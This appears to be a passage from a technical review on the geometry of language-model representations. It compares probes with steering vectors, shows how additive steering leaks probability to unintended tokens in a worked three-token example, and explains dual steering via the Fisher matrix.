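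Whether this is a defect depends on which models we treat as equivalent. Cosines and lengths are meaningful if only rotated copies of a model count as equivalent, but if any invertible linear change gives an equivalent model, only the quantities in the left column of the table are meaningful. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as equivalent.

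### What the outputs determine

The argument so far considered only changes of coordinates by a matrix M. If the representations could change in other ways without changing the outputs, even the left column might not be safe. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) study this possibility by comparing models that assign identical next-token probabilities after every text.

An earlier result, which they restate, covers two models with the same number of dimensions. It requires that one model's final representations span the whole space, and that the differences between its token vectors do too. Under this "diversity condition", a single matrix M relates the two models exactly as above, except that a constant may also be added to every token vector. A linear function of λ is still linear after such a change, so a probe that works in one model has an equally accurate counterpart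 in the other. The outputs determine these linear properties but not lengths or angles.

Parallelism between token-vector differences is also a fact about the model's predictions. For example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when the log-odds between "easy" and "easiest" are the same constant multiple of the log-odds between "lucky" and "luckiest" in every context.

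Without the diversity condition, the models' representations are guaranteed to match, up to an invertible linear map, only in the components that contribute to differences between logits. Suppose the token vectors of a three-dimensional model all lie in one plane. The component of λ perpendicular to the plane doesn't affect predictions, so it can be any function of the text, however nonlinear. A probe could read a concept perfectly from that component, yet adding any multiple of the probe vector to λ would not change any probabilities.

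Marconato and colleagues show that some linear properties still hold here. For example, one can append "Is the text written in English?" to a text and record the model's odds of "yes" against "no". Sometimes a linear function of the representation of the text without the question predicts these odds. If one model has such a function, and the function uses only components of the representation that affect the outputs, then every model with the same outputs has one too.

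Trained models seem to be more regular than this theory requires. Researchers often see parallel differences when they plot representations along the directions of greatest variance, where large arbitrary components would hide them. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold in these models, or that training favours representations without such components. Their theorems assume exactly equal outputs and a shared vocabulary. Picozzi cites later analyses that find limits to what a small KL divergence between two models guarantees about their representations. The outputs also don't determine an inner product, so choosing one requires a further principle.

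### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch base that principle on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without changing the other. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of the two. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot undergo both. A causal inner product is one that makes the token-vector directions of any two separable concepts orthogonal.

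Let g be the token-vector direction of gender, which is the direction shared by differences such as "queen" minus "king". A good steering vector v should have a positive dot product with g and a dot product of zero with the direction of every separable concept, so that the odds between the two tokens in each of those concepts' pairs stay the same. These conditions only apply covectors to a step, so they need no metric. But in a space of d dimensions, they determine the direction of v only if one knows d − 1 other concept directions, which means thousands in a large model. The causal inner product makes that list unnecessary. If K is its matrix, then Kg has a dot product of zero with every direction that is causally orthogonal to g, so v = Kg meets all the conditions.

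To estimate K, Park, Choe and Veitch assume that separable concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary. If someone draws a word uniformly at random and it turns out to be French, this says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Given enough separable concepts to form a basis, the assumption narrows K down to a family of matrices that includes the inverse covariance of the token vectors. The family has d free scale factors, because orthogonality supplies only d(d − 1)/2 equations for the d(d + 1)/2 entries of a symmetric matrix. Park, Choe and Veitch have no principle for choosing these factors and set them all to 1, which gives

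v = Cov(γ)⁻¹g

For the basis concepts, the choice affects the length of v but not its direction.

The covariance in this formula is a special case of the output Fisher matrix. At λ = 0 all logits are zero, so each of the V tokens has probability 1/V and the expected token vector is the plain average m of the token vectors. Hence

H(0) = (1/V) Σ_y (γ_y − m)(γ_y − m)ᵀ = Cov(γ)

Steering with the causal inner product therefore means taking the step Q⁻¹β with β = g and Q = H(0). This step doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, since H(0) transforms correctly and λ = 0 is the same point in all coordinates. It also gives one steering vector per concept for all contexts. However, the causal inner product measures every step as if all tokens were equally likely. In the three-token model, using H(0) turns the probe (1, 0) into a multiple of (1, −0.40), whereas using H at the prediction with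 89% for "father" turns it into a multiple of (1, −0.89).

Multiplying the token vectors by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) and λ by Cov(γ)^(1/2) gives coordinates in which the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product. In these coordinates, a concept's probe and steering vectors have the same direction. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* starts from a shared space of this kind.

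Park, Choe and Veitch tested the inner product on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts that included verb forms, capitalisation, gender and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences within counterfactual pairs aligned with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product, and many of the exceptions made sense. For instance, capitalisation overlapped with most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns.

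*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, objects that such orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including "places [it] should not".

High dimension alone can produce near-zero inner products. The metric uses the covariance to even out the spread of the token vectors, and in a space of 4,000 evenly spread dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in magnitude. Near-zero products are therefore weak evidence that the metric captures meaning.

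Park, Choe and Veitch tested steering on contexts such as "Long live the", where "king" is the expected next word. Adding the gender vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and left those of "King" against "king" almost unchanged. But at the last layer, adding αv changes the log-odds of a pair by α times the dot product of v with the pair's token-vector difference in every context. The test therefore confirms that the gender vector is nearly orthogonal to the difference between the "King" and "king" token vectors, but it adds no independent evidence about behaviour across contexts.

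In 2026 the same three researchers, now with Nief, raised a more basic objection to such tests: "logit differences are not probabilities". In the three-token model, adding a large multiple of (1, −0.9) keeps the odds of "friend" against "father" fixed but shifts nearly all the probability of both to "mother". The "Long live the" example shows a similar problem. At the strongest setting, the five likeliest words were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women", and the last three don't refer to a monarch. The published list gives only ranks, so we can't tell how much probability those three gained.

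### Mean differences and trained probes

The difference of class means, Δμ, is a difference between two averages of representations, so it is a step in representation space. It transforms as λ does, so adding it has the same effect in all coordinates. The type mismatch is therefore an objection to adding probe vectors, but not to the more common practice of adding mean differences. Adding Δμ may still change more than the intended concept, because Δμ contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts.

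A classical probe, the Fisher discriminant, shows how the two kinds of direction are related:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how much representations vary among texts of the same class. Σ⁻¹ acts as a metric that turns the step Δμ into the covector w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, and multiplying w by Σ recovers the step. If both classes are Gaussian with covariance Σ, no score separates them better than wᵀx, where x is the representation.

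Suppose the concept shifts the first of two coordinates by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so Δμ = (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The discriminant is then a multiple of (1, −0.8). It subtracts the second coordinate because that coordinate contains much of the same noise as the first. This raises the AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than one without it, from 0.76 to 0.88. But steering along (1, −0.8) also changes the second coordinate, which the concept does not affect.

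Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this matters in practice, using 14 directions that run from a probe to the mean difference. Thirteen have the form

w_r ∝ (Σ + rI)⁻¹Δμ

and the last is Δμ itself, which w_r approaches as r grows. They varied r from a thousandth to a thousand times τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and the concepts were truthfulness and sentiment. They worked at a layer a little under halfway through each model.

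A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so they compared directions at the same side effect. They measured the side effect as the average forward KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences and, for each model and concept, fixed it at a value between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the margin between the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words.

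In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was closer to the discriminant end than the best steering direction. Probing worked best near r = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. Steering worked best between r = 10τ and r = 316τ. Repeating the comparison at ten depths gave the same order in 59 of 60 combinations.

Sadeghi and Becker explain most of this with a first-order prediction. If only the component of a push along Δμ changes the behaviour, the effect of w_r relative to that of Δμ is its cosine with Δμ times the ratio of the strengths that the budget allows. At the probe end the cosines were only 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as for Δμ. The prediction should therefore be well below 1, as it was:

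| Concept | Model | Predicted at r = τ | Measured at r = τ | Predicted at r = 100τ | Measured at r = 100τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.59 | 0.76 | 1.12 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.63 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 1.51 |
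| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.16 |

The prediction is too low for Gemma throughout. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's Δμ that helps neither to detect the concept nor to steer it, which lowers every cosine with Δμ. As discussed earlier in this section, cosines have this weakness because a component can dominate Euclidean length without affecting the output.

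For sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, intermediate directions also steered better than predicted, so something orthogonal to Δμ must have contributed. Much of this gain arose because the probe was applied to the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only 24 of those words and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the advantage of an intermediate direction over Δμ disappeared in LLaMA and shrank in Qwen. The best probe direction and the best steering direction still differed in all six combinations.

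Mean differences are not a safe default either. With matched texts, the truthfulness effect of Gemma's Δμ fell from 0.56 to 0.19, and the direction at r = τ, close to the best probe, steered 1.3 times as strongly as Δμ. The study is limited as a test of geometry because it holds the side effect fixed only on neutral text, and none of its 14 directions uses the output Fisher matrix. It is good evidence against reusing a probe for steering without checking, but it doesn't establish which metric should convert a probe into a steering direction.

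The distinction between vectors and covectors also determines how to move a direction from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' representations on neutral text. A steering vector goes from model A to model B through the map from A to B. A probe from A has to score B's representations, so it goes through the transpose of the map from B to A. Steering vectors and probes each transferred well only under their own rule.

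Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean differences. They did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the two percentages measure different things, and AUROCs close to 1 leave little room for probes to differ. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes still did better in 9 of 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral ones, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than from a difference between the models.

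## How adding a vector moves probability to unintended outputs

Adding tβ to the final representation λ adds tβ·γ_y to the logit of every token y. Call s_y = β·γ_y the token's score. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so the steered probabilities are

p_t(y) = p_0(y) exp(t s_y) / Σ_y′ p_0(y′) exp(t s_y′)

Additive steering thus multiplies each token's old probability by exp(t s_y), where t is the steering strength and s_y is the token's score, and rescales the results to sum to one. The formula is exact for every t, as long as the vector is added after the last normalisation. Tokens with equal scores keep the same odds against each other, so steering only moves probability between tokens with different scores. This would be ideal if scores measured only the concept, but tokens unrelated to the concept have scores too. A neutral token that scores almost as high as the target and starts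 with more probability gains more probability than the target does.

### The leak in the three-token model

In the three-token model, the prediction for "He is my" starts at 89% for "father", 1% for "mother" and 10% for "friend". The probe β = (1, 0) is exact because the share of "mother" within the pair "father"/"mother" equals σ(β·λ) at every λ. The scores are 0 for "father", 1 for "mother" and 0.9 for "friend".

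At t = 5, steering multiplies the three probabilities by 1, e^5 ≈ 148 and e^4.5 ≈ 90. The products are 0.89, 1.48 and 9.00, which sum to 11.38, so "friend" ends up with 79%. The table follows the prediction as t grows:

| t | father | mother | friend | Share of "mother" within the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 4.7% | 38.6% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 13.0% | 79.1% | 62.5% |
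| 10 | 0.1% | 21.4% | 78.6% | 99.6% |
| 23 | 0.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 100.0% |

The model's most likely continuation is "friend" at both t = 5 and t = 10, even though the intervention looks successful at t = 5 and nearly perfect at t = 10 when only the pair is compared. The target becomes as likely as "friend" only at about t = 23, because its score is just 0.1 higher and it starts with a tenth of the probability.

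The derivative of log p_t(y) with respect to t is s_y − E_t[s], the token's score minus the average score under the current prediction. That average rises with t at a rate equal to the variance of the scores. A token therefore gains probability until the average reaches its score, then loses it. "Friend" peaks at 82% at t ≈ 6.7, when the average reaches its score of 0.9. Only the highest-scoring tokens gain probability at every t, and only the lowest-scoring ones lose it at every t.

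Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove the same pattern for steering with a difference of class means. Their simplified model treats a concept as a set of tokens and assumes that training has fitted the next-token probabilities perfectly. In this model, off-target tokens reach their peak probability at a lower steering strength than target tokens. They regard this as helpful because off-target tokens are already becoming less likely while target tokens are still becoming more likely. The order of the peaks follows from their assumptions, under which every target token outscores every off-target token. That order doesn't limit the height of the off-target peak, which is 82% in the three-token model.

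### The same step in other coordinates

In the equivalent coordinates of the previous section, the vector of "friend" is (0, 1) instead of (0.9, 1), so adding 5β multiplies the probability of "friend" by 1 instead of 90 before normalization. The products for "father", "mother" and "friend" are 0.89, 1.48 and 0.10, and dividing each by their sum gives steered probabilities of 36%, 60% and 4%.

In both cases, "mother" gets 62.5% of the pair's probability, but "friend" has a probability of 79% in one case and 4% in the other. Other changes of coordinates that leave "father", "mother" and β unchanged can give "friend" any score, and therefore any probability between 0 and 1 at t = 5.

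How much probability leaks to unintended outputs depends on where training placed the vectors of neutral tokens relative to the probe. The model's predictions and the probe's accuracy do not determine it. Researchers can measure the leak in a given model, but the result may not hold for another model with the same behaviour.

Adding a difference of class means v has the same effect in all coordinates, and the reweighting formula shows what that effect is. Since a logit is a log-probability plus A(λ), the score of token y is

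v·γ_y = (average of log P(y) over texts with the concept) − (average of log P(y) over texts without it) + constant

The constant is the same for all tokens, so it cancels in the softmax. Adding v favours a token to the extent that the token was more probable after the texts with the concept. For example, if the texts about women in a training set are also more formal, steering with v will favour formal words. Better-matched texts can reduce this effect.

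### What additive steering optimises

Additive steering is the best possible method for one well-defined task. Of all distributions Q with a given expected score E_Q[s] = m, the steered prediction p_t with that expected score has the smallest reverse KL divergence from the original. To see why, write the divergence of any such Q as

D(Q ‖ p_0) = D(Q ‖ p_t) + E_Q[log (p_t / p_0)]

By the reweighting formula, log (p_t / p_0) is t s_y minus a constant, so its average is tm minus that constant for every Q under which s_y has mean m. Only the first term on the right can vary, and it reaches its minimum of zero when Q = p_t. The comparison includes distributions that no λ can produce. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, treated such problems as projections of a distribution onto a convex set.

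*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to robots. Its theoretical model assigns softmax-like probabilities to sequences of movements, and a sequence's score is the physical quantity to be changed, such as how far to one side the robot ends up. In a simulation with 671 candidate sequences, steering strengths of 0, 4 and 8 gave expected sideways positions of 0, 0.134 and 0.255, with reverse KL of 0, 0.27 and 0.98 nats. The rate of increase in expected position matched the variance of the score to about 11 decimal places. The optimality is desirable here because the goal is to raise the score.

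In the language example, the goal is to replace "father" with "mother", and the score is only a proxy for that goal. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common objective for adapting a model to a reward, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty on the reverse KL divergence from the original model. The solution multiplies each output's probability by the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty's weight, then normalises. For a single token, additive steering is this solution with reward s_y and weight 1/t. On this reading, "friend" receives 90% of the reward for "mother", so maximising reward also favours "friend".

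Raising "friend" also adds less to the reverse KL than raising a token that starts at a lower probability. Raising a token from p_0 to p contributes p log(p/p_0), so reaching 79% contributes 1.6 nats from a start of 10% but 3.5 nats from a start of 1%. At t = 5 the steered prediction has an expected score of 0.84 and a total reverse KL of 1.78. Reaching the same score with "friend" held at 10% would require raising "mother" to 75%, which gives a reverse KL of 2.99, so the leak to "friend" is part of the optimal solution.

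### The weight on the pair

Park and colleagues trace the leak to the form of the reverse KL itself. Call the total probability of all tokens in counterfactual pairs the pair mass, S(λ). Assume that the concept has the same probability within every pair, which is trivially true when there is only one. Then the reverse KL splits into two parts:

D(P_λ ‖ P_λ₀) = S(λ)·D_concept + D_off-target

D_concept compares the shares within a pair before and after steering. Here, the share for "mother" is 1.1% before and 62.5% after. D_off-target compares the distributions over everything else, with each pair counted as one outcome. An ideal intervention has D_off-target = 0.

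The difficulty lies in the factor S(λ), which is the pair mass *after* the intervention. A method that minimises the whole sum can shrink the first term by moving probability out of the pairs. In the example D_concept is 2.16 nats, and the two ways of bringing the share of "mother" to 62.5% compare as follows:

| | Pair mass after | S·D_concept | D_off-target | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
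| Ideal intervention | 90% | 1.94 | 0 | 1.94 |
| Additive steering, t = 5 | 21% | 0.45 | 1.33 | 1.78 |

Additive steering changes the off-target distribution substantially but still has the lower total reverse KL. If the share of "mother" were fixed directly at 62.5% and the reverse KL then minimised, the pair mass would still fall from 90% to 51%, with a reverse KL of 1.59 nats. Minimising the reverse KL therefore itself favours leakage. The forward KL weights the divergence within the pair by the pair mass before the intervention, which steering cannot change, rather than by the pair mass after it. Park and colleagues base their remedy on that difference.

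The weight explains only part of the leak, because it is equally present in the second set of coordinates, where additive steering *raises* the pair mass from 90% to 96%. Park and colleagues' argument assumes that the expected score determines the concept's probability, which is not true in the three-token model. In the original coordinates, the expected score is P(mother) + 0.9 P(friend), which can increase without changing the share of "mother". The scores of the neutral tokens therefore matter at least as much as the choice of divergence.

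### When the leak is small

Under exponential reweighting, the expected value of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score, as *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) notes in a study of reward-driven training. Applied to the pair mass, this gives

dS/dt = S(1 − S)(average score of pair tokens − average score of neutral tokens)

where both averages use the current probabilities. At the start of the example, the pair's average score is 0.01 and that of "friend" is 0.9, so the pair mass begins to fall by 0.08 per unit of t. In the other coordinates "friend" scores 0, and the pair mass rises very slowly.

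The formula reflects both conditions that Park and colleagues give for additive steering to work well. In their example, nearly all the probability starts on counterfactual pairs, and every pair token scores higher along the direction than every neutral token. Probability then moves among the pair tokens, because the neutral tokens start with little probability and cannot gain probability relative to the pair tokens.

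The first condition gives weak protection without the second. If "friend" started at 1% instead of 10%, and "father" at 98%, "friend" would still reach 27% at t = 5. The second condition guarantees that the pairs lose no probability, but if neutral tokens hold much of the probability at the start, moving it away from them is also an off-target change.

With a large vocabulary, even neutral tokens that are unrelated to the concept on average can gain a lot of probability. Suppose that "friend" stands for many neutral tokens with a combined probability of 10%, and that their scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The average of exp(ts) is then exp(t²/8), which is 23 at t = 5, so their combined probability rises from 10% to 49%. Most of the gain goes to the few tokens that happen to score high. The average score of neutral tokens is therefore a poor guide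 to how much probability leaks to them, unless their scores also lie close together.

One could instead choose a vector to suit the starting prediction. Adding 5·(1, −0.71) in the original coordinates brings the share of "mother" to 62.5% and returns "friend" to 10%. But a different starting prediction would need a different vector, and "friend" is still at 13% partway along the path, at t = 2. No fixed vector keeps "friend" constant along the whole path, because its unnormalised weight grows as a single exponential, while the pair's combined weight is a sum of two.

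Park and colleagues steered trained models with the difference of mean λ between two groups of contexts and with the difference of mean φ. Adding the difference of mean λ kept the pair mass roughly constant for several concepts, and the off-target KL divergence was correspondingly low, though the ranking of off-target tokens could still shift considerably. Additive steering disturbed the off-target distribution more clearly with the difference of mean φ, which is built from token vectors and so transforms as a probe does. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against adding probes than against adding differences of mean λ.

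### Leaks in trained models

Park and colleagues show probability leaking to an unintended token in Gemma-3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. They used the context "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", after which the model predicts a verb such as "maintain" or "operate". They then added a probe vector for the change from a verb's base form to its third-person form. The model did reach the intended result, "maintains" or "operates", but at intermediate strengths much of the probability went to "to", which is not part of any such verb pair. Because they steered the final representation, the reweighting formula applies exactly, so "to" must have scored above the average while its probability was rising, as "friend" does in the three-token model.

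The test sets include only contexts whose three most likely tokens all belonged to the pairs and together held at least 70% of the probability. This selection favours additive steering because neutral tokens start with little probability.

The paper's other example uses MetaCLIP-2, a CLIP-type model, and steers from cat to dog, starting from the caption "a photo of one cat". A picture of a cat with a bicycle has a natural counterpart, a dog with a bicycle, and steering should move probability from the first to the second. A picture of a cat and a dog has no counterpart, so the paper counts it as neutral. Under additive steering, this picture became the most probable at intermediate strengths, likely because the dog gives it a high score and the cat gives it a fair probability to begin with. This is an error if the goal is to replace the cat, but it might be acceptable if the goal is only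 to have a dog in the picture.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) reports an early test of additive steering, which measured how adding a vector for weddings changed log-probabilities on 500 web documents (about 500,000 tokens). The tokens whose log-probability rose most on average were mainly related to weddings, while those that fell most had no obvious theme and changed less. This is good evidence that the vector reached its target, but it doesn't show which tokens gained the most probability. A change in log-probability measures proportional change, which can be large for a token that stays rare. In the three-token model at t = 5, the log-probability of "mother" rises by 2.6 and that of "friend" by 2.1, so "mother" would top the list even though "friend" has taken most of the probability.

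Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven language models, mostly by steering middle layers towards concepts such as "evil" or "joy". As predicted, the probabilities of most tokens they tracked rose and then fell as steering strength increased. These tokens were all related to the concept and were chosen because they were among the most likely at a very high steering strength, so the result is little evidence about neutral tokens. They also measured the share of sampled texts in which a second language model found the concept. This share usually rose smoothly with steering strength, but for some layers and concepts it did not, because a punctuation mark such as a dash or a full stop was the most likely token over a range of strengths. When they steered the final layer, the tokens that eventually dominated had extreme scores, which follows from the reweighting formula,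 but when they steered intermediate layers, the dominant tokens generally did not have extreme scores.

Sampling can also hide a leak, because a concept's probability may change severalfold while its tokens stay too rare to appear in the samples, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues note. Once an unintended token does appear, sampling can amplify the leak, because the model bases its next predictions on text that includes that token. In Entesari and colleagues' exact formula, the reverse KL over a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over texts that the steered model writes. For example, if the steered model completes "He is my" with "friend", it predicts the rest of the sentence from that word, and its later words can differ from the original model's even where the vector has little direct effect.

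## Steering in the space of expected token vectors

Additive steering moves the final representation λ in a straight line along the probe β, and in the three-token model "friend" takes most of the probability on the way. Park and colleagues propose moving the expected token vector φ in a straight line instead:

φ(λ_t) = φ(λ_0) + tβ

Dual steering adds a multiple tβ of the probe β to the expected token vector φ. When the coordinates change, a probe transforms as the token vectors do. φ is an average of token vectors, so it transforms the same way, and the steered prediction doesn't depend on the coordinates. The softmax still takes λ as its input, so for each t one has to find the λ_t whose expected token vector is φ(λ_0) + tβ.

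### Dual steering in the three-token model

In the original coordinates, φ = P(mother)·(1, 0) + P(friend)·(0.9, 1). Its second coordinate is simply the probability of "friend". The probe (1, 0) has a zero there, so dual steering leaves "friend" alone. The first coordinate rises by t, and the whole rise goes to "mother" at the expense of "father":

P(father) = 0.89 − t, P(mother) = 0.01 + t, P(friend) = 0.10

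At t = 0.5525, "mother" has 62.5% of the pair's probability, the same share that additive steering reached at strength 5. The two methods get there very differently:

| | father | mother | friend | Forward KL | Off-target part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before steering | 89.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Additive steering | 7.8% | 13.0% | 79.1% | 1.93 | 1.11 |
| Dual steering | 33.75% | 56.25% | 10.0% | 0.82 | 0 |

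In the second coordinate system, where the vector of "friend" is (0, 1), the three formulas for the probabilities are the same as in the first. Dual steering therefore gives "friend" a probability of 10% in both systems, while additive steering gave it 79% in one and 4% in the other.

Dual steering is the smaller change only by forward KL, because additive steering has the lower reverse KL, as the previous section showed.

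In terms of λ, both methods start at (−4.49, 1.85). Additive steering ends at (0.51, 1.85) and dual steering at (0.51, −1.68). The dual path is curved, starting in the direction (1, −0.89) but with an overall displacement along (1, −0.71). This curvature keeps "friend" constant throughout, which adding a single vector to λ cannot do.

### Why dual steering minimises forward KL

The general result needs a definition of what should stay the same. Park and colleagues call a prediction concept-factorisable if it has the form

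P(y) = P^W(w)·P^Z(z) for member w of the counterfactual pair z

P(y) = P^Z(y) for a neutral token y

Here P^W is the distribution of the concept (w is 0 or 1), and P^Z is the off-target distribution, which treats each pair as one outcome. Suppose a model gives "father" 40%, "mother" 20%, "brother" 20%, "sister" 10% and "friend" 10%. The female word has a third of each pair's probability, so the prediction factorises. P^W gives "female" one third, and P^Z gives the parent pair 60%, the sibling pair 30% and "friend" 10%.

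The theorem assumes a probe that gives the correct concept probability σ(β·λ + b) at every λ. It considers all representations with a chosen probe score β·λ = c, which form a hyperplane, and makes two claims about the one whose prediction has the smallest forward KL divergence from the original:

1. It satisfies φ(λ) = φ(λ_0) + tβ for some t, so dual steering finds it.
2. If the predictions at λ_0 and everywhere on the hyperplane factorise, it also has the smallest off-target divergence D(P^Z_λ₀ ‖ P^Z_λ).

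The first claim follows from the Bregman formula. As a function of λ, the forward KL divergence is

D(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) = A(λ) − φ(λ_0)·λ + constant

Its gradient is φ(λ) − φ(λ_0). At a minimum on the hyperplane β·λ = c, the gradient must be a multiple of β (the Lagrange condition), which gives the equation for dual steering. Since A is convex, any point on the hyperplane that meets this condition is a minimum.

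Pythagoras's theorem for dually flat spaces gives the cost of choosing any other point. The dual step changes φ along β, and β is perpendicular to every difference between two points on the hyperplane. If λ̂ is the result of dual steering, then for any other λ with the same score

D(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) = D(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ̂) + D(P_λ̂ ‖ P_λ)

In the table, additive steering costs 1.93 = 0.82 + 1.11.

For the second claim, Park and colleagues insert the factorised form into the forward KL, which then splits in two:

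D(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) = S(λ_0)·D(P^W_λ₀ ‖ P^W_λ) + D(P^Z_λ₀ ‖ P^Z_λ)

The weight S(λ_0) is the pair mass before steering, so it doesn't depend on λ. The probe score determines the concept distribution, so that distribution is the same everywhere on the hyperplane. The first term is therefore constant, so whatever minimises the sum also minimises the off-target term. The argument fails for reverse KL because the weight there is the pair mass after steering, which does depend on λ.

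The first claim is about the total change in the prediction, and it is true for any vector β, even one that detects nothing. Only the second claim is about side effects, and it depends on both assumptions.

The smallest possible off-target change may still be large. If the three tokens had one-dimensional vectors, only one λ would give a particular probe score, so dual and additive steering would end at the same point. Gemma-3-4B has about 2,000 dimensions for 262,000 tokens, so the theorem does not determine how much off-target change remains in that model.

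### The boundary of the convex hull

An average of token vectors lies within their convex hull, the smallest convex region containing them. For three tokens, the hull is a triangle. The dual path in the example starts at φ = (0.10, 0.10), runs horizontally and meets the opposite edge at t = 0.89, where "father" would have a probability of exactly zero. No finite λ produces that prediction, and no λ at all corresponds to a larger t.

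In exact arithmetic, the boundary doesn't prevent dual steering from reaching a target probe score. The score grows without limit as φ approaches the boundary, so the path passes every finite score before getting there. The difficulty is numerical, because real predictions are often concentrated on a few tokens, which puts φ very close to the boundary before steering begins.

The hull first attracted attention as a limit on what a model can predict. In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) considered a token whose vector lies strictly inside the hull. Such a point is never the furthest in any direction, so for every λ some other token has a higher logit. The inner token can therefore never rank first, and its probability stays below 50%.

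Demeter and colleagues looked for the effect in LSTM language models, which predate transformers. They averaged the highest probabilities that the top 500 inner words reached in the training text. The average was 0.004% in a model with 50 dimensions and 0.11% in one with 200, compared with 44% and 99% for the top 500 other words. In models that mix several softmaxes, the average for inner words rose from 0.4% with 50 dimensions to 40% with 200. The method for detecting inner words was approximate, but the effect clearly weakened as the dimension grew.

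Later checks suggest that tokens that can never rank first hardly matter in current models. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) developed an exact test for such tokens and applied it to 150 public models in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. Thirteen of the 143 translation models had them, mostly rare and noisy tokens, and none of the seven language models did. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports none in two further transformer language models. There is therefore usually some λ that makes the target token the most likely one, but dual steering still has to handle the boundary.

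### Following the path in practice

Park and colleagues don't solve for λ_t directly. A small step δ in λ changes φ by approximately Hδ, where H is the output Fisher matrix, so a small movement of φ along the probe requires

Hδ = εβ

for a small ε. Repeating this with a fresh H at each point traces the dual path.

The equation has no solution when the prediction is too concentrated. Suppose "father" has 90%, "friend" has 10% and the probability of "mother" is zero to machine precision. Then

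H = 0.09·(0.9, 1)(0.9, 1)ᵀ

For any δ, Hδ is a multiple of (0.9, 1), so it can't point along β = (1, 0). H is a covariance, and the likely tokens don't vary in the direction from "father" to "mother". Park and colleagues report that this happens often.

Their remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix I. Each step of the algorithm then has three parts:

1. Compute H at the current λ.
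2. Solve (H + αI)v = β for v.
3. Replace λ by λ + ηv/‖v‖, where η is a fixed step size.

Where the prediction varies much more than α, v is close to the exact dual direction. Where it hardly varies, H has almost no effect and v is close to β/α, which is a step of additive steering. The algorithm therefore falls between the two methods, and a larger α moves it closer to additive steering.

With α = 0.005, the value Park and colleagues used for both of their models, the step in the concentrated example points almost exactly along (1, −0.9). It raises the logit of "mother" while keeping the odds of "friend" against "father" fixed. After enough such steps, "mother" has a noticeable probability, H has full rank again, and the path can follow the probe. Consistent with this, the cosine between the actual change in φ and the probe in the trained models started low and rose over the first steps.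 It fell later, when the path returned to the boundary and, as Park and colleagues describe it, slid along the faces of the hull.

The drawback is that a little probability leaks to "friend". Along the path with α = 0.005 from the usual starting point in the three-token model, "friend" has about 12% instead of 10% when "mother" reaches 62.5%.

The regulariser also brings back some dependence on the coordinates. Doubling λ and halving the token vectors divides H by four, so the same α is four times as large relative to H. "Friend" then ends at about 16%. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026), a paper on steering earlier layers, proves that a fixed α has this defect. It ties α to the eigenvalues of the matrix, which removes the dependence on overall scale. A regulariser proportional to H(0), the covariance of the token vectors when all tokens are equally likely, would also remove the dependence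 on every other linear change of coordinates.

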